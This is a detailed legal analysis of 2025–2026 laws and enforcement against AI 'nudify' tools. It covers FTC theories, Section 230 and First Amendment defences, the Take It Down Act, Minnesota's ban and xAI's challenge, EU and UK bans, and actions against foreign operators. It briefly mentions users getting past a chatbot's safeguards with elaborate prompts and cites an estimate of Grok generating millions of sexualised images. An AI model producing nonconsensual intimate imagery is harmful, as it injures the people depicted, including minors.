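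Parts of the argument are fairly easy. In the MyEx case, the FTC treated the people in the pictures as "consumers", although most of them had bought nothing from the site, and the court accepted this. A woman can't reasonably avoid the injury when anyone with an ordinary photo of her can upload it. The company could serve customers who undress only themselves or a willing partner just as well if it checked for consent, so the benefit to those customers is a poor reason to allow images made without consent.

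Injury is the difficult part. Nearly all the harm in the MyEx complaint came from publication: the pictures appeared in search results, strangers recognised the victims, and employers found out. A woman whose fake nude stays on one customer's phone may never learn that it exists. The FTC could argue in two ways:

- The company makes later publication likely. Some customers share the pictures, as the cases in schools show, and the test covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury.
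- Making the picture is already an injury, because it violates her privacy and dignity whether or not anyone else sees it.

The argument that later publication causes the injury is safer, because the FTC has relied on such harms before and the company's own marketing could help to prove it. A site that offers to undress an "ex-girlfriend" is soliciting abuse in much the same way as MyEx did. The company would reply that the customer causes the harm by choosing to share the picture. The FTC would then need evidence of how often customers share them, and no good figure seems to exist. The argument that the pictures injure a person's dignity would cover every picture, shared or not, but in 2018 the FTC supported its claims of emotional distress with lost jobs, medical bills and legal costs. A judge might hesitate to find substantial injury without similar evidence.

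The company could also argue that Congress considered this problem in 2025 and chose to punish publishing the images, not making them. The FTC may use public policy as supporting evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main reason. So the FTC couldn't win just by showing that many people want these tools banned.

Even the order against EMP, which bans "disseminating" images through a website or online service, does not ban making them. A nudify site arguably disseminates a picture when it delivers it to a customer, but the judge was dealing with a site that showed its pictures to the public.

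If the FTC won on this theory, it could shut down a tool that Section 3 does not cover, but it would collect little money, because a first unfair practice that breaks no specific rule normally carries no civil penalty. The FTC could seek penalties if it obtained a final order through its own administrative process and the company then violated that order.

In September 2025 the FTC used its general powers in a case over sexual content, reaching a settlement with Aylo, which runs some of the largest pornography sites, after accusing it of doing little to block child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn argued that the settlement would wreck prosecutions of people who share such material. Aylo hosts content and doesn't sell pictures made to order, so the settlement is better evidence of the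 FTC's willingness to act than of how a court would view a nudify tool.

### The Section 230 defence

A company that couldn't win on the facts might turn to Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. *Platforms Face Section 230 Shift From Take It Down Act* (Law360, 2025), an article lawyers wrote for platforms, argues that Section 3 contradicts this rule because it makes a platform liable for leaving up what its users post.

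If a nudify company raised Section 230 as a defense, the FTC's simplest answer would be that nobody else provided the picture. Section 230 doesn't protect a service from claims over content it helped create. The test, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is whether the service was "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the material. The company's model adds the naked body, which is what brings the picture under the Act.

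The company could argue that its model, like a paintbrush, does whatever the user wants. That argument might work for the maker of a general photo editor that some people misuse, but it is much less convincing for a service that exists to add nudity and offers a menu for doing so.

The FTC seems to have had the Section 230 defence in mind in the MyEx case. Users had supplied the pictures, so the agency stressed what the operators had added, such as star ratings, view counts and lists of the "Most Viewed Exs". It alleged that they "develop and create the manner in which" the site displayed the images, wording close to that of Section 230 itself. The defendants never replied, so the argument was not tested. The FTC would have an easier argument against a nudify tool, because the company's software produces the image itself.

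If the FTC gave this answer, it could no longer easily call the pictures user-generated. To prove that the company is a covered platform, it would then have to show that the company makes nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) available in the regular course of its business.

Section 230 is a more serious defence when users post pictures they made elsewhere, as they do on a social network and might in a nudify site's gallery. Congress didn't say how Section 3 and Section 230 interact. According to the Congressional Research Service, platforms have raised Section 230 against other FTC claims of unfair or deceptive practices, with mixed results. A platform could argue that Congress left its immunity intact. The FTC could respond that the Take It Down Act implicitly repeals Section 230 where they conflict. A court would ask whether it can read the two laws so that both have effect.

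Courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without saying so. But if Section 230 blocked every penalty for leaving up a user's post, Section 3 would do almost nothing on the social networks it was mainly written for. The FTC could argue more narrowly that platforms keep their immunity from private lawsuits and state claims but remain liable to the FTC for ignoring valid requests. One version of the Section 230 test, quoted in the Law360 article, refers to liability "under a state law cause of action", and an FTC case rests on federal law. This wording helps the FTC only a little, since the main sentence of Section 230 isn't limited to state law.

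### The First Amendment defence

The Act applies to images because of what they show, so a court would probably find that it regulates speech by its content. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act could face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Under that test, the government would have to show that the law is the least restrictive means of advancing a compelling interest.

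Laws often fail strict scrutiny, but the highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have all upheld state laws against publishing intimate images, and most of them applied that test. One of the six opinions doesn't bind later courts.

These rulings should help the FTC show a compelling interest. They are much less useful for showing that the removal process is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. The state laws punish a person who knowingly published an image or meant to cause harm, and only after a court has heard the evidence. They also make exceptions, such as for matters of public concern. Section 3 requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a signed statement that it is nonconsensual, before any judge has seen it.

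Slade Bond, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, defended the removal process in an April 2025 memo to members of the House. He argued that punishing the person who first posted an image isn't enough, because each new publication harms the victim again. He also argued that the images have little or no value as speech. Critics had objected that Section 3 lacks the exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern that appear elsewhere in the bill. Bond wrote that they had misread it, because Section 3 borrows its definition of an intimate visual depiction from the 2022 law on lawsuits by victims, which contains both exceptions.

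The critics seem to be right on this point. The 2022 law does contain the exceptions, but they limit a victim's right to sue and are in a different subsection from the definition. The Take It Down Act borrows only the definition. An honest request would still not cover pornography that the performer agreed to publish, because the request must state that the image is nonconsensual. The lack of an exception for matters of public concern is more serious.

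Bond's argument is stronger for fake images of minors. In 2005 and 2011, two federal appeals courts held that the First Amendment doesn't protect pictures that combine a real child's face with someone else's naked body, even though the child took no part in making them. A nudified photo of a schoolgirl is very similar. Neither decision covers adults, and Bond's argument about them is weak. He suggests that the public widely regards NCII as obscene, and cites a survey in which 73% of people said they would report it if someone close to them became a victim of deepfake pornography. But people's willingness to report an image doesn't show that it meets the legal definition of obscenity.

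He also notes that victims have filed scores of cases under the 2022 law and that no court has found it unconstitutional. But a month later the Congressional Research Service found no reported decision analysing a free speech defence to such a claim, so the absence of a ruling against the law mostly reflects that defendants hadn't raised the issue.

A nudify company would be an unsympathetic party to bring a free speech challenge. The FTC has accused it of failing to provide a removal process, and it would have to explain how providing one restricts its own expression. It would do better to argue that the Act restricts other people's speech, including that of the adult performers, satirists and protesters the Act's critics worry about. In free speech cases, a court may strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the law could validly apply to the company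 before it.

The FTC could answer that wrongful removals are a small share of the total, but nobody has published the figures it would need to show this. It could also rely on Section 5 of the Act, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down. A judge who struck down the 48-hour rule might therefore leave in place the duty to have a removal process, which is the only duty the FTC has accused the 12 companies of breaching.

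By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on Section 3. In the closest decision that year, a court ruled against xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudify tools. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the court based its decision on the company's delay of almost three months in suing. The first ruling on Section 3 may not settle much either, because a company that ignores the FTC's letters may well ignore its lawsuit too. The agency could then win by default, as it did against MyEx, without anyone having argued either defence.

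## Laws against publishing fake nudes and laws against the tools that make them

The FTC can enforce the removal duties only after someone has published a picture, and the federal crime in Section 2 of the Take It Down Act has much the same limit. It covers knowingly publishing a realistic fake, or "digital forgery", and threatening to publish one. The Act does not make it a crime to create a fake nude and keep it, or to sell the software.

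In 2026, Minnesota, the European Union and the United Kingdom passed laws against the tools themselves. The UK also began to punish people who make fake nudes of other adults, even if they never share them.

### What federal prosecutors have to prove

The U.S. Congress wrote separate offences for pictures of adults and pictures of minors. If the picture is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish it, and that:

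- she did not consent to its publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to cause harm by publishing it, or did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The Act requires either intent to harm or actual harm, not both. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can be guilty if it harms her, even if he didn't mean it to. Her consent to the making of the picture is not a defense, because the Act treats consent to creation and consent to publication separately.

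The condition about commercial exposure could cause trouble for adult performers, because a defendant might argue that a performer who sells nude photos has already exposed what the fake shows. The performer could answer that the body in the fake isn't hers, which seems the better argument.

If the person shown is a minor, consent is irrelevant and prosecutors don't have to prove harm, but they must prove that whoever published the image intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. A pupil could say he only wanted to make his friends laugh, but a jury might well infer from a fake nude of a classmate that he meant to humiliate her.

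| Offence | Maximum prison term, adult shown | Maximum prison term, minor shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real intimate image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real intimate image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

The Act's offences don't apply to images that count as child pornography under federal law, which carries much heavier sentences than the Act's three years for a sexual image of a child.

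A threat to post a fake nude is a crime under the Act only if its purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The Act doesn't explicitly require the picture to exist already, so a threat to make and post one may be enough.

When someone is convicted of publishing a fake nude, the court must order them to compensate the victim. It must also confiscate any personal property they used to commit the crime, which could include the phone that holds their other copies of the image.

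In practice, Section 2 applies mostly to users. A nudify company could also commit the offence, for instance by knowingly showing fakes of real women in a public gallery. If it only gives each picture to the customer who ordered it, prosecutors would face the same dispute as the FTC over what "publish" means.

### The first cases and a proposed right to sue

James Strahler, an Ohio man, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and became the first person convicted under the Act, eleven months after the offence took effect. His case shows that prosecutors will use the law, but it leaves the law's reach largely untested because his plea meant no jury had to decide whether they had proved each element.

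Federal authorities have also made arrests in the Eastern District of New York. If one of those cases goes to trial, the judge may have to define "publish". That definition would matter to the FTC because Section 3 uses the same word.

A victim can't start a criminal case herself, and the 2022 law that lets victims sue may not cover fakes. The proposed DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes the right to sue. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. If the House doesn't approve it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, a victim will need to know whom to sue, so it would probably help more against a former boyfriend than against a stranger using a false name.

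### Minnesota's ban, clause by clause

In June 2024, Molly Kelley learned that a man she considered a close family friend had used photos from her social media to make pornographic pictures and videos of her. He had done the same to about 80 women in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). The federal offence did not exist then, and it would not have covered making the pictures. Kelley and two other victims backed a state bill aimed at the technology, which passed the Senate 65 to 0 and the House 132 to 1.

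Minnesota's ban, *H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf.

Minnesota's law defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. The law uses the state criminal code's definition of an intimate part, which includes the inner thigh and buttocks as well as the genital area and breast. A picture that puts a fully dressed woman in a bikini could therefore break Minnesota's law, although the Take It Down Act would not cover it.

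The definition doesn't mention consent, and the prohibition doesn't mention what the operator knew or intended. The only exemption is for services that require the user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. This seems meant to protect traditional photo-editing software, where a user would have to paint or assemble a convincing nude by hand. A company might also make the odd argument that its chatbot requires technical skill when users need an elaborate series of prompts to get past its safeguards.

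A separate clause forbids anyone from advertising or promoting a nudify service. That should cover affiliates who earn commission by sending customers to nudify sites. It is less clear whether the clause also covers a social network that only carries the ads, because the ban does not change Section 230.

The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The people depicted can also sue for punitive damages, legal fees, a court order against the operator and up to three times their actual damages.

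Minnesota did not make it a crime for the user to nudify someone. A separate bill from May, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), would do so.

According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators, but Minnesota's is the first outright ban.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026. It says the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech by its content and prohibits far more than it needs to.

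Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues for this view in detail, though he obviously dislikes both Grok and Musk. He compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2020 under strict scrutiny. The court relied on several limits in that law. The law covered only people who intentionally shared an image without consent and knew, or should have known, that the person shown expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including for medical treatment, education and matters of public interest.

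The new ban has none of these limits. Suppose a surgeon's software uses a clothed photo of a patient, at her request, to show how her chest might look after an operation. The software's maker could face a penalty because the new image shows a realistic intimate part that the original did not. Few people would want to punish that, and a consent clause would have avoided the problem.

The comparison isn't exact, because the older law can send a speaker to prison, while the ban imposes civil penalties on the supplier of a tool. Minnesota could argue that selling a service that makes fake nudes is a business practice that the state may regulate more freely than speech. But the ban singles out services by what their pictures show, so it may still face strict scrutiny.

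Another weakness is that the ban is a strict-liability law, as Kosseff (2026) describes it in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*. This means a company can be liable without knowing about the violation or intending it. Kosseff, a law professor, expects the appeal to clarify what state of mind AI companies need before a state can hold them liable. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that sellers would stock only the books they had inspected. An AI company that risks $500,000 for every prohibited picture it fails to block might likewise block many harmless ones.

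Minnesota might avoid this problem if a court read the word "allow" in its law to require that the company knew about the misuse or at least tolerated it. That reading would make the law easier to defend, but it would also make it easier for a company with mediocre safeguards to claim it didn't know.

The ban's defenders mostly emphasize the harm from nudification. Jess Hanson, who wrote the House bill, called it "a law designed to protect children from sexual exploitation" in *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a statement published by the Minnesota House. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), cited an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

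These figures make a strong case for some law against such tools, but a weaker one for this law. By the cited estimate, fewer than 1% of the images appeared to show children. The ban covers adults too, and Masnick points out that sexual abuse images of children were already illegal. He thinks a ban limited to AI-made images of that kind might have survived a challenge. Hanson, in defending the law, doesn't explain why it has no exception for consenting adults.

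xAI's position has a weakness of its own. The company told the appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures of real people, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. If those protections worked perfectly, the ban would cost xAI little. Its real fear is presumably of liability for the failures, or of having to block lawful pictures to prevent them.

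### Where the case stands

The rulings in the case have so far rested more on timing than on free speech. District Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to block the ban for a short emergency period, and on 4 September he refused to block it for the length of the lawsuit. He thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, and he found that the public interest favoured the state. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

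The US Justice Department, which prosecutes people under the Take It Down Act, had by then filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Punishing people who publish fakes is consistent with opposing a state's ban on the tools, but the filing suggests that the federal government won't support states that want to copy Minnesota.

xAI appealed on the day of Frank's second ruling, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while it considers the case. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relies on local reporting, says the order was a single sentence with no reasons. Appeals judges normally consider the likely outcome before they grant such a pause, so xAI has some grounds for optimism. Still, an unexplained order is poor evidence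 of how the court will rule. No decision on the merits seems to have followed by early December 2026.

It is also unclear whom the pause protects. News reports describe it as a pause of the ban itself, but xAI originally asked the district court to stop enforcement against xAI. If the order is that narrow, the attorney general could still pursue a dedicated nudify company. And because the attorney general is the only defendant, the order may not prevent victims from suing companies.

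### The European Union's ban

The EU wrote its ban into the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

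The official text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. By early December it had applied for only a few days, too short a time to judge its effects.

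The new Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The person must consent to the making of the material, whereas the American offence depends on consent to its publication.

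For companies that supply a system, the prohibition applies in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The introduction to the law lists examples of safeguards, such as removing certain pictures from the training data, training a model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. A company's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A one-off result shouldn't make a system illegal, since the outcome has to be reproducible.

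The ban covers sound as well as pictures, but not cartoonish images or partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. A separate point, (bb), prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material, and consent is not a defence there.

The ban is weaker against users. It prohibits a "deployer" from using a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would probably fall outside the ban, and any liability would depend on national law.

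The AI Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. Many nudify companies could therefore face only modest fines, although a ban that keeps them off the European market may matter more.

### The United Kingdom's offences

Like the United States, the UK first outlawed publication. In 2023, Parliament made it a crime to share an intimate image, including a deepfake, without consent. It didn't criminalize making a deepfake without sharing it, because the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended against doing so. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, the reasoning was that harm came from publication or the fear of it.

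Parliament changed course within two years, passing a 2025 law that makes it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that they consent. *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult* also makes it a crime to ask someone else for such an image. Under the offence's wording in *Sexual Offences*, the request is a crime even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the person asked is. Both offences have been in force since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

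These offences cover a man who keeps a fake nude on his phone. They are probably hard to enforce, because the police need a reason to look at the phone and the woman may never learn of the picture. The offence of requesting a fake nude should help against forum users who ask strangers to make one of someone they know, since their posts are evidence.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images (section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*). The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering a tool that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" such images, which almost any capable image model can do. But a court would start from the statute, and the words "for use as" suggest that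 the tool's purpose matters.

It is less certain whether the tool offence is in force. Tang (2026), in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, said the Act would take effect on 29 June. But DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, another law firm's note, says the Act is not fully in force and some parts await further regulations. The government's legislation website labels a closely related offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as "Prospective", its term for provisions not yet in force. A British prosecutor may therefore not yet be able to charge a nudify company under section 99.

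The same Act requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours, much as the American law does. Executives can face prison or a fine if they fail without reasonable excuse to remove an image after the regulator, Ofcom, orders its removal. Tang explains that courts will also be able to order offenders to delete intimate images at sentencing. Such an order would help the girl whose classmate has a second fake on his phone more directly than anything in Section 3 of the Take It Down Act.

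### Three cases under each law

The laws differ most clearly when applied to the same facts. The table compares how each law treats a dedicated undressing app, a general image editor that some people misuse, and an adult performer or artist who uses an AI tool to undress a photo of herself. The conclusions are interpretations of the legal texts, written as if Minnesota's ban and the UK tool offence were in force.

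| Law | Dedicated undressing app | General image editor | Performer's or artist's own photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, Section 2 | No offence unless the operator publishes or threatens to publish | No offence by the maker, but a user who publishes a fake may commit one | Lawful, even if she publishes the result |
| Minnesota's ban | Illegal | Illegal if it lets users nudify without technical skill | Illegal for the service, even with her consent |
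| EU ban | Illegal unless it reliably establishes consent | Legal with adequate safeguards | Legal with her explicit consent |
| UK tool offence | Criminal | Probably legal if its maker designed it for ordinary editing | Uncertain for the supplier |

Minnesota's ban would be the easiest to enforce against a dedicated nudify app. An investigator could upload a clothed photo of a colleague who had agreed to the test, and if the app returned a realistic nude, that would be strong evidence of a violation. The state wouldn't need to find a victim because the ban applies even when the person pictured consents. However, the lack of a consent exception is also one of the ban's main weaknesses in court.

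A European regulator would also have to check how the app establishes consent. A box that the uploader ticks shouldn't be enough, because the EU expects suppliers of such systems to be able to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. None of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues would have met that standard in 2024. A company might now try identity checks or a live selfie, and regulators would have to decide whether those checks can be fooled.

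The EU's approach works better for general-purpose image editors. A company that invests in safeguards can keep selling its product, and it has a reason to fix the failures that people report. However, the regulator's case is more complicated, because it has to show that the safeguards fell short of a technical standard that keeps changing. Under Minnesota's ban, the company can't be sure that any amount of effort will protect it, so it may refuse medical images and artistic nudes along with abusive ones.

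A performer who publishes fake nudes of herself on her own website doesn't commit the federal offence, which expressly exempts people who publish pictures of themselves. The UK offence of creating fakes doesn't apply to her either, because it covers only pictures of another person. But there is no reference to consent in the opening words of the UK tool offence, so whether a company could lawfully supply her with the tool would depend on that offence's definitions and defences. In Minnesota she could still make the picture with software that requires real skill, but no company could lawfully offer her a tool that makes it at the press of a button. An artist who often uses AI to undress her own self-portraits would lose more than a performer who can simply take a real photo.

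Those are real drawbacks, but they probably affect far fewer people than nonconsensual fakes do, and a consent exception like the EU's would remove most of them. A law against publication avoids them altogether, but it would have left Molly Kelley without help from federal prosecutors unless the man who made the pictures had published them or threatened to.

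## Operators who are anonymous or abroad

The FTC sent its letters of 20 May by email, which is often the only way to reach a nudify company. If the company doesn't answer, the FTC may not know who runs the site or from which country. It can't easily sue someone it can't identify, and a civil penalty has little effect on an operator with no assets in the United States. The MyEx case was easier because that site belonged to a company in Nevada.

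Other authorities and a few large companies have seized domains, sued site owners under state law, and pressured the businesses that nudify tools depend on. Each of these approaches has led to closures or removals, but these are much better documented than their lasting effects.

### Where the operators are and how they hide

Nobody seems to have surveyed where nudify operators live. The known locations come from cases where someone traced the operator, so they may overrepresent careless operators.

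In 2024, San Francisco sued the owners of 16 undressing sites, many of them overseas. GZERO Media's *San Francisco tackles nonconsensual deepfakes* placed the companies in the United Kingdom and Estonia. In November 2026, *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites with hidden deepfake generators. Researchers traced it to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026). The company reportedly removed signs of its connection to the apps after journalists contacted it.

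A company's registered address may not show where its owners are. Estonia, for example, lets foreigners set up and run a company online. ISD found that many of the 181 sites in its sample belonged to operator clusters. The sites in a cluster share hosting and branding, and the operators spread their business across jurisdictions, which helps them evade enforcement. Closing one site may therefore achieve little, but identifying the people behind it could expose several other sites.

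The payment trail often doesn't help identify operators either. ISD found that many sites display the logos of familiar payment methods to look trustworthy, then route the transaction through a cryptocurrency intermediary. An investigator who makes a test purchase may learn only the intermediary's name. Providers and their affiliates can also advertise anonymously. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes one example, a network of about 45,000 social media accounts that were very likely automated or fake.

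### The FTC's reach over foreign firms

The FTC's authority can extend to companies abroad. The US SAFE WEB Act, a 2006 amendment to the FTC Act, applies the ban on unfair or deceptive practices to foreign commerce if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or if important conduct takes place there. A Hong Kong company that sells Americans fake nudes of their classmates should meet the first condition. Congress renewed the amendment in 2020 and set it to expire on 30 September 2027.

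The FTC would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company. It would have to show that the company deliberately did business with Americans. US subscribers and prices in dollars would be good evidence of that. The FTC would also have to deliver the lawsuit to the company, and a judge can allow it to do so by email if nobody can find a street address.

The FTC could probably win a default judgment, but collecting the money is harder because courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's fines. An injunction may be more useful. It binds the defendant and anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. Whether merely continuing to host a site counts as active help is arguable, but an American host that received a copy of the order would probably drop the site to avoid a dispute.

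The 2006 law also lets the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign agencies and use its investigative powers on their behalf. That could matter more now that the EU's own ban on nudify systems applies, because an Estonian company would find a regulator at home harder to ignore than an American court. As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have publicly used any of these powers against a nudify company.

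### The seizure of CFake

A government that takes control of a website's domain, the address people type to reach it, can send visitors to a police notice wherever the site's owner lives. In the second week of June 2026, US authorities did this to CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published fake sexual images of famous women, including politicians, journalists and athletes. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey said in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* that this was the first seizure of a domain for violating the Take It Down Act.

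A federal judge had to find probable cause that someone was using the domains to commit the Act's criminal offence before issuing the warrant. The Act lets the government confiscate property used in committing the offence, and prosecutors treated the domains as such property.

The affidavit supporting the warrant seems to have covered the main elements of the crime. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, CFake's landing page described its content as altered photos of well-known people, so its operators could hardly claim they thought the pictures were real. One of the women depicted also told investigators that the images were forged, that she hadn't consented, and that they had caused her psychological harm.

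Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and a site's owner normally gets no chance to object before the judge approves the seizure. At trial, the defence might argue that a site that openly calls its pictures fake deceives nobody. That argument would probably fail, because the Act's test is whether the picture itself looks authentic, but the seizure didn't settle the point.

The case began when Italy's cybercrime police told US authorities about the site. On 5 May the US Justice Department sent prosecutors in Paris its information and a server it had seized in the United States. French gendarmes investigated and, on 10 June, arrested an IT worker in Nice on suspicion of running the site.

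The countries cooperated under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Its members can ask one another to preserve computer data before a provider deletes it, and then use formal procedures to obtain it. The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* credits these rules, along with the treaty's provisions on forgery and on the seizure of evidence, with making the operation possible.

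The Paris public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) described a site dating from 2007 that offered more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 victims, with about 50 added a day. Users had created 200,000 accounts, and the site drew nearly 4 million views a month. In the suspect's home, gendarmes found 34.7 ether (a cryptocurrency) worth €48,521, which prosecutors believe came from advertising.

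The heavier of the two French charges is running an online platform that enables illegal transactions, a 2023 offence that is not specific to deepfakes and carries up to seven years in prison. The other, complicity in distributing sexual deepfakes, carries up to three years when the distribution is online. Prosecutors scheduled the trial for 7 July 2026.

CFake was unusually exposed to American law. Verisign, a US company, runs the central register of .com addresses, so a US warrant could redirect both domains. The server was also in the United States, and the suspect lived in a country whose prosecutors work closely with American ones. A site with a foreign domain ending, a foreign host and an owner in a less cooperative country would be much harder to close.

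CFake also hosted its pictures and showed them to any visitor. Prosecutors would have trouble getting a similar warrant for the domain of a tool that only makes pictures for its customers, since it is unclear whether that counts as publishing.

The operator lost two addresses in the seizure, and the arrest makes a quick return less likely. But the published figures cover CFake only before the seizure, so they can't show how many of its users moved to similar sites or how many pictures they had already downloaded.

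### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited undressing sites in August 2024, almost two years before the FTC's letters. He brought the case in the name of the People of the State of California, and his office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) called it the first of its kind. Chiu later recalled that two of his litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, had texted him an article about girls targeted with fake nudes.

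A finished fake contains no mark that identifies the site that made it, as Chiu's chief deputy, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). A victim who wants to sue therefore usually can't tell which company to name. The city can sue without matching each picture to a site, because it can base its case on what the sites offer to everyone.

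The city alleges violations of state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child pornography. It also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a public lawyer sue over a business practice that another law prohibits. The defendants' marketing should help prove that the pictures are nonconsensual. One site told customers not to waste time taking a woman on dates when they could use the site to get her nudes.

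Chiu didn't know who owned some of the sites when he filed, so the complaint listed several defendants as "Doe", the usual American placeholder for an unknown person. Once a case is under way, a plaintiff can subpoena companies that serve a site for records that may reveal its owner. In March 2025 the city filed an amended complaint that named previously unknown owners and added more sites.

The first settlement came two months later. Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), Briver's sites had let users make pictures of children as well as adults before they closed.

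By February 2026 the case concerned 22 nudifiers. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants, two of whom had settled. He said it expected default judgments against at least three companies, Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, and was still trying to serve one individual. Defirex and CodeBionic Labs have "OÜ" after their names, the Estonian abbreviation for a private limited company. Even if the city wins a default judgment, it may need help enforcing it from a foreign court or from companies that provide services to the sites.

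The city reported a total of 10 closures in June 2025 and 11 the following February. One more closure in eight months suggests that the easier ones came first. The count is the city's own and includes sites "no longer accessible in California" as well as sites that have gone offline. A site that blocked Californians but still served everyone else would therefore count as a closure.

The San Francisco City Attorney said that certain domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and registries, which manage those addresses, had been willing to help take sites down. This may be the lawsuit's most useful lesson for the FTC, because a cooperative registrar can disable an address even if no one has found its owner.

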